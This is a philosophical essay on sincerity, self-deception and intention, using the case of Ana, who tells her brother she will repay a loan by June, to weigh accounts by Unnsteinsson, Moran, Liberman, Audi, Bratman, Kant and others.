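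His test case is a conversation between a speaker and her personal assistant, whose job is to buy a birthday present for a friend called Peg. The speaker says, "A golden bathtub would be nice." People can use that sentence to assert that Peg ought to have a golden bathtub, or merely to add one to a list of ideas. The speaker firmly believes that Peg should have one, but golden bathtubs are expensive and frivolous, and the speaker would be ashamed to think of herself as someone who believes such things. So she takes herself to be making a suggestion.

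Suppose the assistant comes back with a gold chaise longue. If the speaker had only been suggesting a bathtub, the chaise longue would be acceptable. Unnsteinsson thinks the assistant has misunderstood her, and needed to recognise her hidden belief to understand her. For an intentionalist, this means she had a hidden intention to communicate the belief, and this intention helped determine what she meant.

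The expressionist reaches the same result for a different reason. The speaker hasn't decided to deceive anyone, so she wants to express whatever attitude she actually has. That attitude is a firm belief, and the sentence is suitable for expressing it, so she expresses the belief without noticing.

Unnsteinsson assumes, for both theories, that a speaker is sincere only if she has the attitude she expresses. So if her hidden belief determines which attitude she expresses, it also determines whether she is sincere. He claims only that implicit attitudes have at least as strong a claim to this role as explicit ones when the two conflict, and probably a stronger one. Even an equal claim would refute the idea that conscious attitudes are privileged.

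### Premises a critic can deny

The expressionist argues that the speaker wants to express her actual attitude, which is a belief. It doesn't follow that she wants to express a belief, because she doesn't know that her attitude is one. Unnsteinsson himself makes a similar point about Lois Lane. It seems false that Lois believes Clark Kent can fly, even though Clark is Superman and she believes that Superman can fly. The bathtub speaker would be mortified to learn that she had expressed a conviction. An expressionist could instead argue that the belief caused her to speak. That argument is better, but the causal claim would need support in each case.

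A critic can question what the assistant has to recognise in the intentionalist half of Unnsteinsson's argument. The assistant who buys the bathtub may simply be good at reading his employer, just as a waiter may see from a customer's face that he hates the soup he has just praised. The waiter has learned what the customer thinks, but that isn't what the customer meant. Unnsteinsson accepts that people reveal a great deal that isn't part of what they mean, and he uses this to explain why Freudian slips are poor evidence for his thesis. He also accepts that if the speaker intends to communicate only a suggestion, the hidden belief doesn't compete with it. So this half of his argument needs a hidden intention as well as a hidden belief. He finds it plausible that a self-deceived speaker would have such an intention, but the chaise longue example doesn't prove that.

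The premise that matters most for this dispute is that a sincere asserter believes what she asserts. Unnsteinsson calls this close to a consensus, but Mellor and Ridge deny it. Someone who agrees with Ridge can accept everything Unnsteinsson says about meaning and still judge the bathtub speaker by what she believes about herself. The speaker would then be sincere, because she believes that she is only speculating and that her words express speculation. Unnsteinsson also counts her as sincere, because she has the belief she expresses, so the case can't show which view is right.

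Unnsteinsson compares his method to that of climate scientists, who trust a result more when several incompatible models produce it. But if every model contains the same assumption, their agreement is no evidence for that assumption. Intentionalism and expressionism differ about meaning, but he adds the same condition on sincerity to both, so their agreement doesn't support that condition.

The two sides do disagree about another of his characters, Gunnvör, who lives in Iceland and treats the rocks where elves are supposed to live with great respect. But she doesn't want to seem superstitious, and scoffs at the idea that she believes in elves. One night she wants to dance at a club called The Tipsy Elf, which admits only believers. Intending to lie, she tells the gatekeeper, "I believe in elves."

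Ridge and Stokke would call her insincere. Unnsteinsson concludes that she is unintentionally sincere, because she has the belief that she is trying to fake. He grants that the answer may be indeterminate, and that she may be "a bit" insincere because she was trying to be. He also points out that she might later realise that, after years of evasion, she had told the truth. This fits both views equally well, because Sartre's prisoner would still have lied even if he later learned that his comrade really was in the cemetery.

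Gunnvör's words raise a further problem because they are a self-report. She wants the gatekeeper to believe that she believes in elves, but her implicit belief is that elves exist, which is not a belief about herself, so the attitude she communicates does not seem to match the one she has. Unnsteinsson replies that she is drawing the gatekeeper's attention to her belief, and that a speaker is insincere only if she lacks some "appropriately related" attitude. Ana, who is seeking a loan, would need the same reply to count as sincere, because she intends to repay but does not believe that she intends to. Whether she is sincere then depends largely on which attitudes count as appropriately related, and Ridge would say that the only relevant one is the belief she lacks.

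### Sincere speech and genuine speech

Unnsteinsson's *Authentic Speech and Insincerity* (2023) distinguishes whether a speaker has the attitude she expresses from whether she wants the listener to have it, since either can be true without the other. He calls an assertion sincere if the speaker believes it, and genuine if she really wants or intends the listener to believe it as a result. An assertion that is both is authentic, and one made without that aim for the listener is fake.

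Most ordinary lies are therefore insincere but genuine. The lying Ana doesn't intend to repay, but she wants her brother to think she does. Bald-faced lies are different. In one of the *Godfather* films, a witness called Pentangeli testifies that he never knew any godfather, after giving a written statement that he did. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Stokke counts this as a lie told without any intention to deceive. Unnsteinsson thinks such statements aren't really lies and classes them as inauthentic assertions, which are both insincere and fake.

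The distinction changes the usual account of orders. Searle would call "Go home now!" insincere if the speaker doesn't want the listener to go, whereas Unnsteinsson calls it fake. He thinks a sincere speaker must have the attitude she is trying to produce, which here is the listener's intention to go home. Nobody can have another person's intention for them, so an order to someone else can be fake but not insincere.

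People can also be insincere when they give orders to themselves. Unnsteinsson describes a parachutist at the door of a plane who shouts "Jump!" to herself. Her command is genuine because she hopes it will make her intend to jump, but insincere because she has no such intention when she shouts it. Similarly, a man who tells the mirror "I'm not bald", hoping to convince himself, is lying to himself if he believes he is bald.

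All four versions of Ana want her brother to believe that she intends to repay, so they are all genuine. If he says "You never meant it", he can't be complaining that she didn't want him to believe her. The Ana who keeps the money is more like the parachutist. She may honestly want to be someone who intends to repay, and may say "I intend to repay you by June" partly to encourage herself, but wanting to have an intention is different from having it.

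### Two verdicts on the money-keeping Ana

For Mellor, Ridge and Stokke, the Ana who keeps the money is sincere whether she is reporting her intention to repay or promising to do so. She believes that she intends to repay, knows what her words express, and has no conscious attitude that conflicts with them. Her planning may show that she is wrong about her own intention, but it can't make her insincere.

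If hidden attitudes can decide sincerity, and her planning shows that she has no intention to repay, her promise is insincere, as it was on Searle's view. It is less certain whether her report is insincere, because she would tell anyone who asked that she intends to repay, but she never relies on that belief when she decides what to do with her money. Whether such a merely explicit belief is enough for a sincere report depends on what self-deceived people believe.

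The bathtub argument doesn't establish this harsher verdict, because Unnsteinsson restricts it to sentences that could directly express either of the competing attitudes. "It's raining" can't directly express a belief that it isn't raining, and "I intend to repay you by June" can't directly express an intention to keep the money. So Ana's two attitudes don't compete to determine what she means, which is that she intends to repay. A critic who calls her insincere has to assume that sincerity requires having the attitude one expresses, and Ridge rejects that assumption.

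The argument would apply to a vaguer sentence, but with an odd result. Suppose Ana tells her brother, "June would be a good time to pay you back." She could be announcing a plan or just suggesting an idea. She thinks she is announcing a plan, but repaying him in June is really only an idle thought. The expressionist would reason that because she is trying to be sincere, she expresses the attitude she actually has, the idle thought. She would therefore be sincere, and her brother would have misunderstood her.

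The intentionalist can't agree with him here. The bathtub speaker secretly wanted the assistant to discover what she believed, since otherwise Peg wouldn't get her bathtub. Ana secretly wants to keep the money, which she can do only if her brother thinks she has a plan to pay, so she has no hidden intention to let him know that the plan is an idle thought. On the intentionalist theory she therefore means that she plans to repay, and if sincerity requires her to have that plan, she is insincere. The two theories agreed about the bathtub speaker but disagree about Ana because only the bathtub speaker had a hidden motive to reveal her hidden belief.

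## Sincerity as a commitment the speaker takes on

When Ana tells her brother that she intends to repay him, he learns something about her mind, or thinks he does. He can also hold her to what she said. If he orders the new roof because of it and June passes without a payment, he can demand an explanation, and she can hardly reply that she was only describing how she felt in February. The accounts so far treat sincerity as a match between a speaker's words and some mental state of hers. Other philosophers think this leaves out much of what her listener relies on, because she also makes herself answerable for what she tells him.

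### What a mind-reader would miss

Moran (2005), in *Problems of Sincerity*, begins with the ancient philosopher Plotinus, who imagined that souls freed from their bodies would have no use for speech, since each would see what the others were thinking. If people value sincere words only because they reveal what the speaker believes, then speech is a poor substitute for telepathy, because a listener risks being lied to.

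Moran thinks this picture misses what people do when they address each other, and his clearest example is an apology. Sometimes a man's face and behaviour show that he is sorry more reliably than words could. The person he hurt may still want him to say so, though she doesn't need more evidence of his remorse. When he apologises, he owns up to the remorse, addresses it to her and takes some responsibility for her knowing about it.

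Moran therefore separates two senses of "express". A liar expresses a belief he doesn't have, and the way he lies may also express contempt for his listener. If we find out that he felt no contempt, we no longer say he expressed any. But he did express the belief, even though he didn't have it, because he did so deliberately. Sincerity matters only for this deliberate kind of expression.

Telling someone a fact also commits the speaker. A teacher who leads a student through a proof makes assertions, but the student can check each step and needn't care what the teacher believes. Someone who tells a stranger the way to the station asks the stranger to take his word for it, and he has to be ready to explain what he meant and why he thinks it is true. A telepath who discovered the same belief would have to judge alone how reliable it was. If telling only supplied evidence about the speaker's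 beliefs, a liar could protest that he had merely given his audience some evidence and let them draw their own conclusions.

Moran writes about beliefs, but his argument seems stronger for intentions. Williams (2002), in *Truth and Truthfulness*, points out that a person can drop an intention, but not a belief, just because she feels like it. Promises protect the listener against such changes of mind. Suppose Ana's brother read her mind in February and saw a firm intention to repay by June. If she decided in March to repay by December instead, he could still complain about the debt, but not about the date, since June had only been her private plan.

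Treating sincerity as a commitment makes the speaker answerable to the listener, but gives him somewhat less assurance that what she says is accurate. Moran agrees with Mellor that a sincere speaker says what she takes herself to believe. He can accept that sincere speakers are sometimes wrong about themselves because he assumes that people are generally right about their own beliefs. He doubts that we would have a practice of taking each other's word if they weren't. That assumption is safer for someone's beliefs about train times than for her account of her own motives, where a mistake is often convenient for her.

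### Promises and resolutions

Liberman, in *The Mental States First Theory of Promising*, gives a more exact account of what a promiser takes on. Some philosophers trace the duty to keep a promise to the expectations it raises. But a notoriously unreliable man raises no expectations when he promises something, and he still ought to keep his word. Liberman traces the duty to the state of mind that every promise expresses. Her argument has three premises:

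1. A promise expresses a resolution to act, on condition that the other person accepts.
2. Anyone who makes such a resolution is committed to acting on it unless she has a good excuse.
3. Anyone who publicly expresses a state of mind takes on the commitments that normally come with it, whether or not she is in that state.

An ordinary intention is too weak for the first premise. Someone who says "I promise to come to your show, and at the moment I intend to, but I may get a better offer" hasn't really promised, though there is nothing wrong with having such an intention. A resolution is meant to survive better offers, so Liberman's requirement for a sincere promise is stricter than Searle's. If the gambling Ana intended to repay but left herself free to reconsider, her promise was insincere even though her report of the intention was true.

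To support the second premise, Liberman describes someone who eats pizza every day and resolves to try a Thai restaurant, then goes to the pizzeria because it is easier. Eating pizza isn't irrational, but abandoning the resolution for no better reason is. This failing is private, but it becomes a wrong to someone else when the resolution depends on that person's agreement. Suppose you tell an elderly neighbour that you will mow his lawn only if he keeps agreeing to the plan, and he does. He can resent your backing out even if you warn him, whereas his landscaper, who overheard you, has no complaint once you have warned her.

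The third premise, which Liberman calls the determination claim, makes liars answerable too. She says she can't fully defend it. Her main argument is that people can't read minds, so it would be unfair to expect a listener to work out which statements are sincere. She also finds the same pattern in other speech acts. For example, if Betty tells her spouse Anna that she forgives her for missing their anniversary dinner, but says it only to avoid a quarrel, Betty still gives up the right to keep blaming Anna.

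The appeal to fairness is least convincing in the cases supposed to favour the theory. A listener who distrusts the promiser doesn't take the promise at face value or plan around it, so it is unclear how the listener has been treated unfairly. Liberman can reply that the listener was entitled to take the promise at face value, whether or not he did. But that entitlement is very close to the obligation her theory is meant to explain. She does claim only a weak obligation in such cases, like that of a passenger who promises a stranger in the next seat to write a bad review of the airline.

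### Saying what the listener needs

If the listener's reliance matters this much, a speaker may sometimes owe him something other than her own opinion. Hinchman (2013), in *Assertion, Sincerity, and Knowledge*, imagines that Sheila, who has a dangerous nut allergy, has split a muffin with Aaron, who merely dislikes the taste of nuts. He asks whether it contains any. She thinks this very unlikely, but with her health at stake she doesn't treat the question as settled, and so doesn't believe that the muffin is free of nuts. With no time to say more before the subway doors close, she tells him that there are none. Hinchman thinks she has done nothing wrong, because her evidence was easily good enough for Aaron's purposes and he could have resented her silence.

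Hinchman concludes that either a sincere speaker needn't believe what she asserts, or insincerity isn't always a misuse of assertion. He prefers the first option but leaves both open. For simplicity, he assumes that belief doesn't come in degrees. If it does, the case looks less dramatic, because Sheila thinks the muffin is probably free of nuts, and on Marsili's view that would be enough to make her assertion sincere.

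Another of Hinchman's cases is closer to Ana's. Siegfried believes that Ann's spouse is having an affair, and he happily gossips about it. When he meets Ann, he doesn't feel entitled to tell her, because she has so much more at stake, though he may still believe it. Likewise, Ana's brother is about to commit to paying for a roof, so a casual confidence that would be enough for an entry in her own diary may not justify telling him "June".

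But in the case where Ana keeps the money, she has no such hesitation. Hinchman requires a speaker to help her listener believe what she thinks the evidence warrants for someone in his position, and Ana sees no reason to doubt that she intends to pay. Hinchman loosens the connection between speaking properly and believing what one says, but he still judges the speaker by her own view of the evidence.

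### Living up to one's words

McGeer (2007), in *The Moral Development of First-Person Authority*, gives conduct a larger role. She wants to explain why people normally defer to what others say about their own minds. A common explanation is that each person has the best view of her own mind. McGeer argues against this with a thought experiment from Moran, in which a woman perceives all her own thoughts and desires with perfect accuracy but has no influence over which ones she has. She would be like a telepath who happened to be reading her own mind, and something would be badly wrong with her as an agent.

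According to McGeer, people have authority over their minds because they help to shape them. When a woman says what she wants or intends without inferring it from her behaviour, she has considered what attitude the situation calls for and committed herself to having it. Philosophers call such a statement an avowal. She then has to bring her conduct into line with it. If Ana avows an intention to repay, she keeps the avowal true by saving, turning down an expensive holiday and remembering why. If her brother points out that her actions don't match her words, she can retract what she said, apologise, explain herself or change what she is doing.

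Williams thinks that sincerity at its simplest is a lack of inhibition, because people spontaneously say what they believe and have to adjust what they say in order to be insincere. But spontaneous speech is of little use to others if it keeps changing. The title character of Diderot's *Rameau's Nephew* openly declares whatever is in his mind, and may declare something very different later. Williams says that if someone's declarations change too often for reasons internal to him, they express only "propositional moods" and not beliefs.

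Other people steady such a mind by relying on it. If a speaker isn't sure what he thinks but is talking to someone who trusts him, he has to decide whether he can let her believe what he says. In deciding that he can, he may come to believe it himself. Williams thinks something similar happens with desires.

This suggests a fifth Ana, who is undecided in February. Sometimes she pictures repaying her brother, and sometimes buying a new car. When he asks, she says "I intend to repay you by June", sees how much he is counting on it, and starts saving that week. She had no settled intention before she spoke, but it would be odd to call her insincere, because she was making up her mind as she said it.

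Williams also explains how a wavering mind can settle in the wrong way. He thinks that much of what passes through people's minds when they deliberate consists of wishes, which may develop into beliefs or into desires they act on. These two routes aren't securely separated. Ana might like the thought of repaying in June so much that she comes to believe she will, without ever planning to. If the Ana who keeps the money reached her clear conscience that way, speaking to her brother steadied her opinion of herself but not her intention to repay.

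### A commitment that nothing honours

The Ana who keeps her money readily accepts responsibility verbally. She answers for what she said, as Moran expects a speaker to do, when she explains to her brother why the standing order should wait. But she does nothing with her money that supports what she said.

By Moran's definition Ana is sincere, though he grants that the responsibility a speaker assumes can be "shallow, confused, or deluded". On Liberman's theory her promise is insincere if she has made no resolution, though she is still obliged to keep it. McGeer's account of authority shows most clearly what is wrong in Ana's case, although it doesn't offer a test of sincerity. On that account, explanations and excuses can help bring a person's actions back into line with her words, but Ana's excuses let her go on acting contrary to what she says.

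Whether Ana has accepted a commitment depends on what acceptance involves. A guest who says yes to an invitation has accepted it, even if he never meant to go. But a man who says "I accept your argument" and then reasons exactly as he did before hasn't accepted it, even if he honestly thinks he has. As with the invitation, saying yes is enough to give Ana's brother rights against her. If her sincerity depends on accepting the commitment, however, her acceptance must be more like accepting an argument, because otherwise she would count as sincere even if she were lying. The commitment must therefore be able to motivate her to some degree.

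McGeer's account suggests that a speaker who accepts a commitment must be influenced by it, but that it need not be her dominant motive. The gambling Ana saved all spring, and if she confesses to her brother in May, apologises and starts saving again, her commitment is still affecting what she does. Requiring the commitment to outweigh other motives every time would be too strict, because it would imply that Ana never accepted hers and that every promise broken through temptation was insincere from the start.

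The Ana who keeps the money fails even this weaker requirement if the commitment has no influence on her, but it is hard to establish that it has none. Seeing her brother's leaking roof in June might shame her into borrowing the money to pay him. In that case the commitment had some influence on her all along, although nobody could have told from her planning in the spring.

### Being accountable and being sincere

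A critic might object that this view confuses sincerity with accountability. The lying Ana also gave her word, and her brother can hold her to June just as if she had meant it. Liberman describes a traveller who cons people in a remote town out of their cash, promises to pay them back and disappears. He owes them the money partly because he promised it, yet he was plainly insincere. If liars take on the same commitments as honest people, taking on a commitment can't be what makes a speaker sincere.

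Neither Moran nor Liberman treats sincerity and commitment as the same thing, so this argument refutes only those who do. For Moran, a speaker is sincere when she says what she takes herself to believe, and her responsibility as a speaker explains why sincerity is worth having even when she is wrong about herself. For Liberman, a sincere promiser has made the resolution that her promise expresses.

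Putriningrum, in *The Importance of Sincerity*, reconstructs Moran's view as two conditions. The speaker must let the listener know what she is taking responsibility for, and she must not consciously hold back what she believes. The lying Ana fails the second. But Putriningrum argues that the two conditions don't fit together well, because a speaker with no wish to mislead may still be confused or self-deceived about what she is committing herself to. Petra, panicking in a forest, shouts that there is a bear before she has any clear idea whether she is stating a fact or raising the alarm, so her companion can infer little from her sincerity about what she would stand by.

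Unlike Petra, Ana knows that she is giving her word, but the worry about self-deception does apply to her. Moran could say that her brother has her word whatever is going on in her mind, and can hold her to it. That gives him grounds to complain in July but little reason to expect the money in June. Putriningrum thinks that a promise normally gives firmer assurance than an ordinary assertion because the speaker can make it come true. Ana has the power to keep her promise but isn't using it.

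A better reply to the critic distinguishes having a commitment from accepting it. The lying Ana has a commitment but privately rejects it, while a sincere speaker accepts the commitment her words create. This explains why liars are both accountable and insincere. It doesn't settle the case of the Ana who keeps the money, because she believes she accepts her commitment. If that belief is enough, she is sincere for much the same reason as on Ridge's account. If acceptance has to influence what she does, she may be insincere for a reason closer to Searle's.

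One advantage of asking about acceptance is that her brother can raise the standing order again, point out that she has already put it off once, and see whether she sets it up. He doesn't need to reconstruct her intentions from her bank statements.

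## When a stronger contrary motive defeats a claim to intend

Suppose Ana's brother raises the standing order again and she finds another reason to wait. He may well conclude that she has always wanted to keep the money more than to repay it, and so never intended to repay it. He is applying a dominance criterion to action, by which a speaker doesn't have the intention she reports if a stronger contrary motive governs what she does. He is considering her motives for repaying or keeping the money, not any ulterior motive she had for speaking to him.

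If he is right, what Ana told him was false. Showing that she was also insincere requires a further argument, and some philosophers deny that a stronger motive makes her statement false at all.

### Audi's analysis of intending

The clearest basis for the brother's reasoning is an analysis that the philosopher Robert Audi published in 1973. Audi explains intending entirely in terms of wants and beliefs, and Bratman, in *Two Faces of Intention*, lists him among the philosophers who explicitly defend such a reduction. On Audi's analysis, a person intends to do something, A, if and only if he meets three conditions:

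1. He "believes that he will (or that he probably will) do A".
2. He "wants, and has not temporarily forgotten that he wants, to do A".
3. He has "no equally strong or stronger incompatible want", and no set of incompatible wants that are jointly as strong. If he does have such wants, then he must have temporarily forgotten them, or not believe that he has them, or have temporarily forgotten his belief that he can't satisfy them and also do A.

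If Ana wants a car as much as she wants to repay her brother, or more, and knows that she can't afford both, she doesn't intend to repay him.

The condition is hard to apply when several weak wants compete with a strong one. Harwood's *For An Amoral, Dispositional Account of Weakness of Will* defends talk of stronger and weaker desires by pointing out that people rank their preferences all the time. But ranking Ana's wants separately doesn't show whether her desires for a holiday, a new phone and a better sofa together outweigh her desire to pay off the debt.

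The exceptions in the third condition matter more, because under them Ana may have intended to repay even if she keeps the money. Suppose she has some wish to repay, believes that she will, and would honestly deny wanting to keep the money. Then she doesn't believe she has the want that outweighs her wish to repay, so by Audi's conditions she intends to repay and her report is true. Now suppose she admits that she would like to keep the money but thinks this wish is weak. Then she doesn't intend to repay, because the exception covers people who don't believe they have a want, not people who misjudge its strength. This is odd, because she is more wrong about herself in the first case, where she does intend to repay.

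Perhaps the exception exists because nobody can weigh up a want she doesn't know about, but Ana's brother needs a test without it. Sinhababu (2013) offers one in *The Desire-Belief Account of Intention Explains Everything*. He thinks that a human intention is a desire joined to a belief that some behaviour would make its object more likely. The desire must be strong enough to make the person start on that behaviour, without further reasoning, once she believes the moment has come. If an opposing desire would prevent this, she has no intention, and Sinhababu makes no exception for opposing desires she is unaware of. So if Ana would only make another excuse in June, she doesn't intend to hand over the money.

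But a person can expect and want to do something, have no stronger contrary motive, and still not intend to do it. Wayne Davis, another philosopher who explains intending through belief and desire, imagines that someone has pushed John out of a helicopter over a trout pond. John expects to scare the fish when he lands, and wants to, because his arch-enemy is fishing there. He seems to meet Audi's conditions, but he doesn't intend to scare the fish. Ana would be in a similar position if the bank were about to take the debt out of her bonus and she were merely glad about it. These cases don't refute her brother, who claims only that a stronger contrary motive rules out an intention.

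### From a false report to an insincere one

The brother's full argument has four steps:

1. Ana's wish to keep the money is stronger than her wish to repay it.
2. Nobody intends to do something while a stronger contrary motive governs her.
3. So Ana doesn't intend to repay, and her report that she does is false.
4. So her report was insincere.

The last step doesn't follow, because Ana may have believed her report. For it to follow, the brother has to add that she was aware of something, and it isn't obvious what.

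Her report was insincere only if she realised that she hadn't made up her mind to repay. Knowing that she had a contrary motive isn't enough, because most people who repay a debt know that they would rather keep the money if they could. Nor is it enough that she knew the contrary motive was stronger. She might have thought, "I want to gamble more than I want to repay him, but I've made up my mind to repay." If Audi is right, she was wrong to think that she intended to repay, but she believed it when she said it. If she did realise that she hadn't made up her mind, she would be the lying Ana, and her brother could call her insincere without comparing the strength of her motives.

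The criterion is more useful for judging promises. On Searle's view, if a stronger motive rules out Ana's intention to repay, her promise is insincere even if she is unaware of this. To call her promise insincere because she has a stronger motive to keep the money, her brother needs both Searle's sincerity condition and a test like Sinhababu's. Audi's analysis won't support the charge if she would honestly deny wanting to keep the money.

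### Intentions that survive a stronger desire

Bratman and Holton reject the second step of the brother's argument because they think an intention is a distinct state of mind, not just a person's strongest desire. On Bratman's account, an intention to repay can still control what Ana saves and spends when she momentarily wants to be at the casino more than anything else. A resolution in Holton's sense is meant to resist a contrary desire, so it would be useless if it vanished whenever that desire became stronger.

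At six o'clock one evening, Ana's urge to gamble becomes stronger than her wish to repay, and at nine she places a bet. Holton and Audi can agree that by nine she no longer intends to keep her savings intact. On Holton's definition of weakness of will, she has revised her resolution, and on Audi's analysis, a contrary want has defeated it. They disagree about the three hours in between. Audi's conditions imply that she lost the intention at six, assuming she knew what she wanted and knew she couldn't have both. Holton can say that she still had it and was struggling to keep it.

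Now suppose that she goes home at nine without betting. Holton can say that she kept her resolution. A defender of Audi has to say either that she stopped intending to repay at six and started again at nine, or that the urge was never really the stronger motive. The first answer seems strange, because she was fighting to keep the intention the whole time. But if the urge counts as weaker merely because she didn't act on it, then "stronger" just means "acted on", and calling a motive stronger doesn't explain why she acted on it.

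In *How is Willpower Possible?*, Sripada (2012) describes the underlying puzzle. Using willpower seems to require that a person most wants both to act on a wayward desire and to resist it, which seems impossible. Sripada thinks earlier solutions allow for too few kinds of self-control, and suggests that the mind is divided. If he is right, Ana may have no single strongest motive, and anyone who applies the dominance criterion would have to say which part of her mind they mean.

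Sinhababu thinks that desires with suitable beliefs can account for the features of intentions that Bratman describes. Desires motivate people, direct their attention and drive their reasoning. For example, a man may already know enough to work out how to get into his house without a key, but not do so until he is locked out and wants to get in. Ana's wish to repay could similarly keep her mind on how to save. Sinhababu also points out that desires grow stronger when people vividly imagine their objects. This is a problem for him because a photograph of the leaking roof would strengthen one of Ana's wishes and the lights of a casino would strengthen the other. People's plans are usually steadier than that, as Bratman's view would lead us to expect. Sinhababu could reply that the wish to repay remains stronger through most of these changes.

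On another view, an intention depends even less on which desire is stronger. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a theory on which someone who intends to do something is already on the way to doing it. A traveller can be on the way to the station and never arrive because she gets distracted. Likewise, the Ana who gambled was on her way to repaying while she saved, but the Ana who kept the money never started to repay.

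A contrary motive may defeat an intention even if the person ends up not doing what they were tempted to do. Harwood discusses one of Audi's examples, in which a man who thinks he shouldn't drink struggles with himself, gives in and forms the intention to drink, but finds the bottle empty. Audi thinks the man's will has still failed. Similarly, if Ana sets out for the casino with her savings and finds it closed, she has given up her plan, even if she later repays on time.

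Harwood goes further and calls a guard weak-willed because he could never bring himself to shoot a woman who attacked him, even if he thought he should. Harwood says this even though no woman ever attacks the guard. Suppose Ana would gamble her savings away if she ever walked past a casino, but there isn't one in her town, and she repays her brother in June. If a mere disposition to give in could defeat an intention, then Ana never intended to repay him, even though she planned to, saved all spring and paid on time. That is very hard to believe, so the dominance criterion is plausible only if the contrary motive has to be active in her.

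The two camps therefore agree about the money-keeping Ana more often than one might expect. If none of her planning serves repayment, Bratman can deny that she intends to repay without measuring her desires. They disagree more about the gambling Ana, because her planning did serve repayment for as long as she kept it up.

### Thirty days

The strength of a motive may also depend on when we measure it. Suppose that, thirty days before a debt to her brother is due, Ana tells him she intends to repay it. Every day she can either add to her savings or gamble with them, and if she gambles even once, she will lose everything too late to start again. Her wish to repay is stronger than her wish to gamble on nine days in ten. If the days are independent of each other, she has a slightly less than even chance of getting through the first week without gambling, and about a 4 per cent chance (0.9 to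 the power 30) of getting through all thirty days.

| When we measure dominance | Dominant motive |
|---|---|
| On the day she speaks | Repaying, with a probability of 90 per cent |
| On each later day, when she acts | Repaying, until the day she gambles |
| Over the whole period, by counting days | Repaying, on about 27 days out of 30 |
| Over the whole period, by the outcome | Gambling, with a probability of about 96 per cent |

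Measuring her motives on the day she speaks makes sense because her sincerity depends on her state of mind then. But on one day in ten, the urge to gamble would be stronger when she spoke. Under a simple strength test, her report would then be true on Tuesday and false on Wednesday, although her plan was the same on both days.

The motive that prevails when she acts is only indirect evidence of what she intended when she spoke. If she gambles, she may never have been committed to repaying, or she may have been committed and later changed her mind.

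Judging by the outcome of the whole period is worse. Ana will nearly always end up gambling the money, even though gambling is the weaker motive on most days, because she only has to give in once. If she could repay the whole debt by holding out for a single day, the same motives would give her a 90 per cent chance of repaying it. The 4 per cent figure therefore reflects how hard the task is as well as how much she wants to repay, so it would be unfair to infer from it that she hardly wanted to.

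We should therefore ask about her state of mind on the day she speaks, and not only about which desire is strongest then. If Bratman is right, her sincerity depends on whether she has settled on repaying and whether this is guiding her plans.

Ana might be settled on repaying and still not have noticed how poor her chances are. Kierkegaard explains in *Purity of Heart Is to Will One Thing* that someone contemplating the good sees it all at once, as an observer can see a whole country in an artist's sketch. But if the observer were set down in the country itself, which stretches for miles, he might not recognise it or find his way. Ana may similarly picture repaying as one decision, when it will take thirty separate decisions.

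If Ana does work out the odds, Audi would say that she doesn't intend to repay, because she doesn't believe that she probably will. In a passage quoted by a critic on Hist-Analytic, a philosophy website, Audi says that if he thought his chances of helping a stranded motorist by driving to the station were very slim, he could only hope to help by doing so. On this account, Ana merely hopes to repay, even though her wish to repay is stronger than her urge to gamble. Her claim to intend fails because of what she expects, not because of which motive is dominant.

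The critic on Hist-Analytic objects with the example of a wartime tail-gunner who doubts that he can shoot down an enemy plane, then finds that he has more ammunition than he thought and sees smoke coming from his target. It seems wrong to say that he acquires an intention halfway through, since he is doing nothing different. Ana's case raises the same problem. Once she has held out for twenty-four days, her chance of getting through the remaining six is 53 per cent. If intending requires believing that one will probably succeed, she only hopes to repay during those twenty-four days and then starts intending to, though she does the same thing every day.

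Sinhababu's account avoids this result because he doesn't require the agent to expect success. A basketball player who throws from beyond the halfway line in the last second intends the ball to go in, though he knows it probably won't. His teammates would be upset if he said afterwards that he hadn't intended it to. *Intention, Belief and the Irreducibility Thesis* notes Holton's further suggestion that an intention may not require any belief about success. The basketball case is convincing, but the player may fail because he misses, whereas Ana may fail because she chooses to do something else.

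Bratman and Holton could also question the 4 per cent figure, which assumes that Ana's success on one day does nothing to help her on the next. A person with a resolution doesn't decide afresh each morning whether to keep it. If whatever helps Ana hold out on the first day tends to help her on the others too, her chance of lasting all thirty could be far higher, up to 90 per cent, with the same average chance of holding out each day.

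She could also arrange on the first day for all her savings to go into an account she can't touch. Her wish to repay would then have to be the stronger motive only once. If she knows her odds and intends to repay, she has a very strong reason to do this. Refusing without a good excuse counts more heavily against her claim to intend to repay than one lapse would.

### Which motive sets the terms

Kant suggested a way in which one motive can rank above another without being felt more strongly. In *Religion within the Boundaries of Mere Reason* (1793), he argues that everyone has both a moral incentive and the incentive of self-love, and that good and bad people differ in which one they make the condition of the other. A good person pursues her own happiness only if it is compatible with her duty, while a bad person does her duty only if it is compatible with her happiness.

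Kant was judging a person's whole character, not the sincerity of her statements. But his test helps with a kind of self-report that a comparison of strengths handles badly, such as "I'm repaying you because it's right." Suppose Ana pays on time and also hopes for another loan. To find out whether she was telling the truth about her motive, we would need to know whether she would have paid if no loan had been available. As long as paying serves both motives, her conduct looks the same whichever one she has put first. (The psychologist Daniel Batson has tried to pull such motives apart in experiments.)

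Under Kant's ordering, giving in to a temptation also differs from having planned to give in. He calls a person frail if she has adopted the right principle but finds it weaker than her inclinations when she has to act on it. The Ana who gambles is frail in roughly this sense. If she had instead meant all along to repay only if nothing more enjoyable came up, she would have made repaying conditional on her own pleasure. Her brother would then have good reason to complain that she left out this condition when she said "I intend to repay you by June".

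Jech (2013), in *To Will One Thing*, describes a similar relation between the things that people love or care about. One concern conditions another if the person cares about the second as a means to the first or as part of it, or if the first limits or guides the second. For example, a teacher's love for her family may limit how much importance she gives to her students. Some conflicts between concerns are only about scheduling, as when a child loves both video games and good grades. If Ana can repay in June and buy her car in the autumn, even a very strong desire for the car need not threaten her intention to repay. Whether she lets the debt limit what she spends on the car matters more than which of the two she wants more.

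Sinhababu ties intention to the strength of desire, but he also allows that a weaker desire can be someone's only motive. In an example he develops from Kieran Setiya, a man wants the satisfaction of writing a book, but wants even more the kind of immortality it could win him. If he has a strong enough desire not to act on the wish for immortality, he can write for the satisfaction alone. His claim to be doing so would then be true, even though a stronger desire also favoured writing the book. Sinhababu adds that this takes self-knowledge and that attempts to choose one's motive may fail.

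Kierkegaard is stricter, calling a person double-minded if he wills the good only "up to a certain degree". One such man is easily moved by talk of a loving Providence and believes he has faith in it. But when a suffering person asks for help, the man, having troubles of his own, sends him away. Kierkegaard says the man has refuted his conviction by his action, since the only proof that someone has a conviction is "that his own life actually expresses it".

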